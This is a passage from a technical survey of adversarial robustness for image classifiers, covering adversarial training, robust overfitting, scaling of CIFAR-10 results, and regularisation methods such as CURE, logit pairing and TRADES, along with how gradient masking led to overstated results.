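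Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD was missing much stronger adversarial examples by running it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The attacks ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. This has held up well on their CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was less than two percentage points lower under the later and stronger AutoAttack than under PGD.

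The same holds for most later models. RobustBench lists a best known robust accuracy of 57.14% for a network that scored 57.20% under AutoAttack, and 64.20% for one that scored 64.25%. Larger drops tend to occur when a developer adds something to an adversarially trained network. For example, MeanSparse inserts an extra operation into Bartoldson's network, which raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to bypass the operation lowered the score to 73.10%, which is below the network's score without MeanSparse.

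Adversarial training can still produce masked gradients if the training attack or loss is poorly chosen. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a loss that gives extra weight to misclassified images. Its accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Replacing cross-entropy with the difference between two scores in the training attack also caused masking, and one network's accuracy fell from 61.53% under PGD to 55.18% under the stronger attacks. These networks remained much more robust than undefended ones, but PGD greatly overstated their robustness.

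### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and colleagues, 2020) showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. This is called robust overfitting, and it usually begins soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Ordinary image networks, by contrast, can train for a very long time without getting worse on new images.

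The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the version of the network that did best during training. For a CIFAR-10 model with an L2 budget of 128/255, it reduced the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that the original method with early stopping matched the best methods of the time, so the newer losses appeared to add nothing. Gowal and colleagues partly disagree, because TRADES with early stopping still beat the original method by 1.1 points in their tests. They chose the stopping point using 1,024 images kept out of both training and the final test.

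Averaging the parameters over the course of training also reduces overfitting, but does not eliminate it, because the earlier, better parameters gradually lose weight in the average. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows that overfitting disappears when training includes 500,000 additional photographs. It also disappears with a million images from a diffusion model, but not with a million from two other kinds of image generator.

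Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the images. They drew 10,000 images from each source and found each one's closest match among the CIFAR-10 training photographs, the test photographs and the other samples. For CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, the closest match was a training photograph 84% of the time and a test photograph 4% of the time. For the diffusion model, the figures were 22% and 20%. CutMix images therefore stay close to the training photographs, while diffusion images match test photographs about as often as training ones.

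### The CIFAR-10 record

Robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen by about 30 points since 2017. After Gowal and Rebuffi, the next large gains came from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Most of the networks are WideResNets. In WideResNet-70-16, 70 is the depth in layers and 16 is the width relative to a standard network.

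| Model | Network | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
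| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The table mixes better training methods, larger networks and more data. Holding the network fixed helps to separate them. Four results use WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million parameters:

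| Training of WideResNet-28-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original method with early stopping (Gowal and colleagues) | 50.80% |
| Adding TRADES, parameter averaging, a smoother activation and longer training (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 54.44% |
| Adding 1 million synthetic images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 60.73% |
| 20 million images from a better generator, with longer training (Wang and colleagues) | 67.31% |

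The improvements in method add about 3.6 points here, and the synthetic images, together with the longer training they allow, add about 12.9. In separate tests on this network without added data, Gowal and colleagues attributed 1.1 points to TRADES, 1.4 to parameter averaging and 0.8 to SiLU, a smooth replacement for ReLU.

Network size matters less than training data. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, more than seven times as many as the smaller network. It beat the smaller network by 2.7 points without added images and by 2.8 with 500,000 added photographs. Adding the photographs improved the smaller network by 8.6 points and the larger one by 8.7.

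Those 500,000 photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was used to select and label the ones that looked most like the ten classes. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection at several sizes. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised robust accuracy from 57.29% to 59.12%, but a million lowered it slightly, to 58.89%. The additional images were probably less relevant, since the classifier labelled them with lower confidence.

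Synthetic images avoid this shortage. Rebuffi and colleagues used generators trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs, so their method needs no outside images. Yet training on a million synthetic images alone gave better robustness than training on the 50,000 originals alone. Wang and colleagues then used a better diffusion model and up to 50 million images. Their method also improved robustness on CIFAR-100, where WideResNet-70-16 gained 8 points to reach 42.67%, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where a smaller network gained about 1.8 points.

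Bartoldson and colleagues showed that Wang's network was too large for the computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's 267 million. A larger network and a much longer training run, which processed 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, raised this to 73.71%. The recipe has changed little since, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still treats Wang's as the leading framework. It reports further gains, with 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images, from also training the classifier to match the internal representations of the diffusion model that made them.

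### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and uses attention to combine information across them. These networks overfit easily on small datasets, and WideResNets beat them on CIFAR-10 for years. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers with Wang's synthetic images. Their smaller model, ViT-B/2, had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were synthetic.

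The largest gains came from training larger models for longer. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 had 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and the larger ViT-L/2 had 72.17%. Training ViT-B/2 for three times as long raised its accuracy to 72.52%, while training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs raised its accuracy to 74.97%. At 50,000 images per epoch, 10,000 epochs amount to 500 million images, as many as were used to train Bartoldson's network.

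Wu and colleagues used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, so they tested whether it explained their results. It improved a WideResNet by only 0.1 points, but ViT-B/2 needed it, reaching just 75% clean accuracy with the usual optimiser.

The reported gain of 3.9 points is over an older record of 71.07%, and the gain over Bartoldson's model is 1.3 points. The result also depends on AutoAttack, and RobustBench did not list the model in April 2026. But AutoAttack has been reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, so the figure is more credible than the higher one Habibi and colleagues reported for their oscillator network.

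### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what more computation would buy. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that scaling cannot remove. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. For high-quality images, the best use of extra computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

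Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. The 73.71% model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, about a billionth as many.

The formula predicted the results of models that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it, and led them to a more efficient network, so it is a good guide near the sizes they tested. The 90% limit is much less certain, because it is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude, and two versions of the formula give different values for $E$. Both versions also describe a single family of networks trained in one way, so a better architecture or algorithm could follow a different curve.

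### Images that no longer show their original class

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that a change within the budget doesn't alter an image's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that this was false for some of the remaining errors. To check, they asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

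People classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 points below their accuracy on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had made these pictures look like a different animal or vehicle.

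If people could correctly classify all the images the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. That is close to the 90% limit from the scaling formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both. But the two figures measure different things, because both rest on attacks aimed at the network. The human figure does not measure how well people would do against changes designed to fool people.

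The study has two other weaknesses: all three people belonged to the research team, and some images were unclear before the attack, since even the unaltered versions caused mistakes. But these weaknesses probably don't account for the few hundred images in which people confidently see the wrong object, so part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% comes from a flaw in the test. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. This figure can't be compared with other models' leaderboard scores, because an attack on another network would make different images invalid.

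### The price in clean accuracy

A ResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%. This is probably partly because some useful clues are smaller than the changes an attacker is allowed to make. For example, if photographs of ships were on average 2 levels bluer across a thousand pixels, this would help a network recognise ships in ordinary photographs. But an attacker who may change each value by 8 levels could reverse the difference, so adversarial training would teach the network to ignore it.

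More data has reduced the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. Gowal's network had 85.29% clean accuracy with no added images and 91.10% with 500,000 added photographs. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reached 95.76%, above the 94.78% of the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. However, the best undefended models now get nearly 100%, so this comparison understates the remaining loss.

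### Weak protection outside the training budget

The objective covers only changes in $\Delta$. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply against attacks just above that value. The accuracy of one of Durgule's clothing-image networks likewise collapsed at twice its training budget. Training with a budget slightly larger than the test budget can help a little. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.80% to 51.81% by training at 9.6/255.

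The effect of adversarial training on robustness to other kinds of change is less predictable. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that further training on attacked images made ResNet-50 models generalise better to changes in an image's structure, but not to changes in its colours.

Robust networks can classify images very differently from people when the images are far from any photograph. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures for which two of the classifiers strongly preferred different classes, then asked sixty people to choose between those two classes. The classifiers agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would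 give. Each person's answer matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The four figures have to average about 50%, because each person's answer matches exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers. But a classifier whose judgements matched people's could have scored over 85% at the others' expense, and none stood out. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that had no part in making the pictures, which is a fairer comparison. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

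This is consistent with Bartoldson's finding that people and a robust network sometimes make the same mistake. The images in that finding lie within 8/255 of a real photograph, and the network was trained to respond to such images as people do. The generated pictures lie farther from any real photograph, where the training objective does not directly constrain the network.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to one class. They adjusted random noise until the network was at least 90% sure it was, for example, a cat, then estimated how many independent directions such images vary in. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 to 20 directions. The images that an ordinary network confidently called a cat varied in about 3,060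 of the 3,072 possible directions, and most looked like noise to a person.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller sets of such images, but even the most robust networks' sets were far from the human figure. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires shrinking these sets. The correlation fits that view but does not show which causes which, and their mathematical argument covers only a simplified case where each set is an ellipsoid.

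## Regularisation

Regularisation here means adding a penalty to the training loss that grows when the network's output changes a lot near a training image. The network then minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda R(\theta, x)$$

where $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The main attraction is cost. Adversarial training runs a multi-step attack on every batch, while many penalties need only one or two extra gradient computations. Several of the cheapest penalties turned out to give almost no robustness, and a short derivation helps to explain why.

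### From the worst-case loss to the input gradient

FGSM, the one-step attack, treats the loss near an image as linear and moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Each value then adds $\epsilon$ times the absolute size of its gradient entry to the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

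To first order, the min-max objective of adversarial training under an L∞ budget is the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the input gradient. Under an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient, and the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's L2 norm.

Suppose a CIFAR network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, which is a loss of 0.105, and the entries of the loss gradient with respect to the input have an average absolute value of 0.01. The absolute values of the 3,072 entries sum to 30.7, so an attack that can change each input value by up to 8/255 has a predicted effect of raising the loss by 0.96. This would reduce the probability of the correct class to 34%. If training makes the gradient entries ten times smaller, the predicted probability falls only to 82%.

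Robust networks have small input gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that the gradients' average L1 norm was 3,892 for an ordinary ImageNet transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one with the same architecture.

### Penalising the slope at the image

The simplest method adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the loss. Drucker and Le Cun proposed this in 1991 to improve accuracy on new images, long before adversarial examples became a concern. They called it double backpropagation. One backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the image, and another differentiates the penalty with respect to the parameters.

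*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used the penalty as a defence against adversarial attacks. It reported at least as much robustness as adversarial training, with slightly more than twice the usual training time per batch. This robustness did not hold up when Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The network had 95.34% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031.

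Double backpropagation is also slow on large networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids it by estimating the penalty from the difference in loss between two nearby points. This cut ImageNet training to 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and the paper again reported results competitive with adversarial training.

The Jacobian penalty works on the network's scores instead of its loss. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of every class score $z_k$ with respect to every input value, which for CIFAR-10 has 10 × 3,072 entries. The penalty is the sum of their squares:

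$$R = \|J\|_F^2 = \sum_k \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

A small change $\delta$ moves the list of scores by about $J\delta$, whose length is at most $\|J\|_F \|\delta\|_2$. Shrinking $J$ therefore limits how far any small change can move any score, and the penalty can be computed without the correct label. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds the penalty in a second phase of training, after the network has reached high accuracy. In the MNIST experiments of *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), the norm of the Jacobian was 1.1 with the penalty and 21.5 with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Test accuracy was about 99% in both cases, so clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to the size of the Jacobian.

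Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, tried to control what the gradient looks like. The input gradients of adversarially trained networks loosely resemble the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Their method, JARN, trains the classifier to produce image-like gradients. A small adaptor network $A$ converts the gradient into the range of an image, and a discriminator $D$ learns to distinguish the result from real photographs. The classifier minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of

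$$\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(A(\nabla_x L)))]$$

while the discriminator maximises the same expression. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, JARN's accuracy was 98.1% under 40-step PGD, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Chan and colleagues also reported gains on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 model at 0.26% under AutoAttack.

The theory behind JARN was weak from the start. It relies on a theorem that a network's robustness, estimated from its slope, cannot exceed the sum of a further term and a measure of how well the gradient lines up with the image. Raising this upper bound does not necessarily make the network more robust.

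Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, avoid gradients with respect to the input altogether. For each image they draw a random change $\rho$ that moves every value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and penalise the difference between the outputs at two opposite corners of the budget:

$$\|f(x+\rho) - f(x-\rho)\|^2$$

A further term penalises the network when different ReLU units are active at the two corners, so that it computes its answer in roughly the same way at both. The method needs about two extra forward passes. Jin and Rinard report 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against a PGD attack adapted to the defence, and a verified accuracy of 21%.

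RobustBench lists an early model from this work at 1.35% robust accuracy. It cannot be the verified network, whose robust accuracy is at least 21%. The leaderboard figure therefore does not refute the later results, but it shows that the penalty can fail almost completely. This may be partly because the penalty samples random corners. As the linear example in the first section showed, a random change moves the score far less than an aimed one, so the penalty can be small while the worst change is still large.

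### When the loss curves

The first-order approximation uses only the slope at $x$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add the next term:

$$L(x+r) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

The Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how fast its slope changes. If the loss rises by 0.1 per level at $x$ in some direction, with a curvature of 0.1, then over 8 levels the slope adds 0.8 to the loss and the curvature adds ½ × 0.1 × 8² = 3.2. A gradient penalty would act only on the 0.8. A network can even satisfy the penalty with a loss that is flat at the training image but climbs steeply a few levels away, which is gradient masking.

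Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived limits on the smallest L2 change $r^*$ that fools a two-class model, assuming the second-order approximation is exact. If $c$ is the rise in loss needed to change the label, $g$ the gradient and $\nu$ the largest curvature, then

$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

With $c = 1$ and a gradient of length 1, the guaranteed distance is 1 if the loss has no curvature and 0.5 if its curvature is 4.

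Their experiments pointed the same way. Fine-tuning a network on attacked images sharply reduced the curvature of its loss. To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained for low curvature directly, with a penalty called CURE:

$$R = \|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the FGSM direction, which is the sign of the gradient rescaled to length 1. The penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a small distance $h$ along $z$. Checking one direction is enough in practice because the loss curves most along the gradient. The cosine between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

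CURE fine-tunes an ordinary pretrained network for only 20 epochs, with two backward passes per update. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way had 41.4% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. With 100 steps, accuracy fell only to 41.1%, and the black-box attack SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Neither result suggests gradient masking, and the reported robustness has mostly held up, as RobustBench lists the model at 38.50%. RobustBench labels the network ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the paper's WideResNet, not its ResNet-18.

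This seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, but the two findings are compatible because slope and curvature are different properties. A linear model with large weights is easy to fool because its slope is steep. A robust network needs a slope that is gentle and stays gentle across the whole perturbation budget.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the first-order approximation itself. They define

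$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

and it follows that no change within the budget can move the loss by more than $|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$. Their objective penalises both parts:

$$L(x) + \lambda\, \gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\, |\delta_{LLR}^\top \nabla_x L(x)|$$

where $\delta_{LLR}$ is the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong. Finding it takes a short search by gradient steps, so this penalty, unlike CURE, looks for a worst case within the budget.

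The idea of penalising $\gamma$ came from measuring it during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With one or two attack steps, $\gamma$ was around 10, so the loss was highly nonlinear near the images. With four or more steps, it dropped to around 0.1. The penalty lets training use fewer steps without making the loss this nonlinear, and it made training on ImageNet five times faster. The ImageNet network kept 47% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, measured on 1,000 images. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness that can occur in one-step adversarial training.

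### Logit pairing and its re-evaluation

Logits are another name for a network's class scores. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed to penalise differences between the logits of two images. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with attacked copies $\tilde{x}_i$, adversarial logit pairing adds

$$\lambda \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \|z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i)\|_2^2$$

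to the adversarial training loss. Ordinary adversarial training tells the network that both versions are cats. Pairing also tells it that an attacked photograph should look more like its own original than like any other cat.

Kannan et al. also tried two variants of adversarial logit pairing that use no attacked images and so need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, usually from different classes. They meant it only as a control experiment and were surprised when it seemed to work. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tested logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits.

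The main result for adversarial logit pairing was 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255, compared with 3.9% for the paper's version of adversarial training. But the attacks took at most 10 steps.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the defence's own evaluation code lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Under this targeted attack, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

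Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface for the defended network than for an undefended one. Gradient-based attacks needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the training departed from the min-max objective in two ways. The training loss included unaltered images, and the attacks used in training aimed at particular wrong labels instead of simply raising the loss.

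Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but replied that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% figure has therefore not been directly refuted, but nobody outside the team could check it.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) then tested all three variants on three datasets. They trained the clean-pairing and squeezing models themselves because no official ones existed. For each model, they searched over PGD step sizes and step counts, then restarted the attack from many random points, up to 10,000 per image on MNIST.

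| Model | Dataset and budget | PGD with default settings | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST, 0.3 | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Half adversarial training, with adversarial pairing | MNIST, 0.3 | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 16.0% | 6.7% |
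| Half adversarial training, with adversarial pairing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.8% | 10.5% |

Some models were trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looks far better than adversarial training under the default attack, but its accuracy falls almost to zero under the strongest attack. On MNIST, a single run of SPSA reduced logit squeezing's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. This suggested gradient masking, but SPSA still overestimated accuracy by nearly 50 points. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

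Adversarial logit pairing kept a real but small benefit. On CIFAR-10, it added a few points of robust accuracy to adversarial training. On MNIST, its effect ranged from +1.7 to −2.3 points depending on the training mix, but differences of that size mean little with only 1,000 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, it added 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial pairing acts mostly by keeping the logits small, much like squeezing. If so, reducing the penalty doesn't necessarily make a network more robust, because dividing every logit by ten makes a squeezing penalty much smaller without changing any predicted label, on clean or attacked images.

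### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, also compares a network's outputs on an image and its attacked copy, but it chooses the attacked copy to make that difference as large as possible:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. It is 0 when they are the same. If a two-class network gives probabilities of 90% and 10% for the original image and 50% and 50% for the attacked one, the divergence is 0.37.

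The reasoning starts from an exact split. Under attack, a network fails on an image either because it was wrong already or because it was right but lies within $\epsilon$ of a point where the label changes:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The loss on unaltered images is a proxy for clean error, and the KL term is a proxy for boundary error. The two can conflict, so the weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues give an example with points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stretches of length $\epsilon$ whose correct class alternates. A classifier that follows this pattern has perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, since an attacker can always move a point into a neighbouring stretch. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both.

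The trade-off appears on CIFAR-10 too. For a ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

A training update resembles one in adversarial training, except that the attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image. This is because the KL term is at its minimum, zero, at the original image, so its gradient there is also zero. The KL term needs no label, so training can also use unlabelled images.

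With $\beta = 6$, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps gave 56.43%, which suggested that PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples. AutoAttack gives 53.08%, so even the long PGD run overestimated robust accuracy by about three points. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost a similar amount, from 47.04% under PGD to 44.04% under AutoAttack, and TRADES kept a lead of about nine points. Some of that lead came from the training schedule, as the early-stopping experiments in the previous section showed. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) derives a family of smooth adversarial losses and reports higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting tested, including under AutoAttack.

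### When TRADES overstates robustness

TRADES can produce masked gradients, and whether it does may depend on the random seed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$ and a batch size of 256, changing only the seed. One run had 24.41% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while another had 28.72% and 10.42%. Choosing between them by PGD accuracy would select the second network, which has about half the AutoAttack accuracy of the first.

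Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack by at least 8 points. With the batch size at 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the counts were:

| Dataset | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

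Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made the problem more common. The published CIFAR-10 model's 53.08% robust accuracy is not in much doubt, because the model used $\beta = 6$, where instability was rare, and was tested with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. TRADES baselines are more doubtful in papers that use harder datasets, a lower $\beta$ and only a PGD test.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues tracked a quantity called FOSC. After $k$ attack steps from $x$ to $x^k$, it equals

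$$\epsilon \|\nabla L(x^k)\|_1 - (x^k - x)^\top \nabla L(x^k)$$

The first term is the gradient penalty from the start of this section, measured at the attacked image. It is the largest rise in loss that the current slope would allow within the budget, starting from the unaltered image. The second term is the part of that rise the attack has already used. A FOSC value near zero means the attack has converged, and a large one means the gradient still points towards part of the budget that the attack has not reached. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped within an epoch while PGD accuracy barely moved. At about the same time, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on unaltered ones, which means the attack was making the images easier to classify.

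Some runs recovered on their own after one large parameter update. Li and colleagues induced such updates by adding noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC crossed a threshold. Average AutoAttack accuracy for the unstable seeds rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% for stable runs.

### Penalties alone and penalties on attacked images

RobustBench has tested one CIFAR-10 model for most of these methods. The figures are for a budget of 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES.

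| Penalty | Where it measures the change | Network | Clean accuracy | First reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | Gradient at a noisy copy of the image | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 98.1%, on MNIST at 0.3 | 0.26% |
| Manifold | Random opposite corners | ResNet-18 | 90.84% | 40%, for a later model | 1.35% |
| CURE | Two nearby gradients | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
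| Local linearisation | Worst error of the linear prediction | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | Worst change in output | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 53.08% |

The methods that search for a bad point within the budget did best, and those that sample at random or only reshape the gradient did worst. CURE, which takes a single step in a well-chosen direction, falls in between. However, the methods were tested on different networks, and a larger network usually gains a few points, so the 0.24-point lead of TRADES over local linearisation doesn't show that TRADES is the better method.

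Qin and colleagues compared four of the methods on one architecture, WideResNet-40-8 with a smooth activation function. Their weak attack used 20 steps, and their strongest targeted each wrong class separately.

| Method | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| Local linearisation | 56.44% | 52.81% |

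Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack but third under the strongest. It loses 8.2 points between the two, while local linearisation loses 3.6, as one would expect if a straighter loss surface makes even weak attacks effective. Qin and colleagues trained all four models themselves, so they may have tuned their own method, local linearisation, most carefully, but its result under the strongest attack is almost identical to the later AutoAttack result.

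### Gradient penalties on large models

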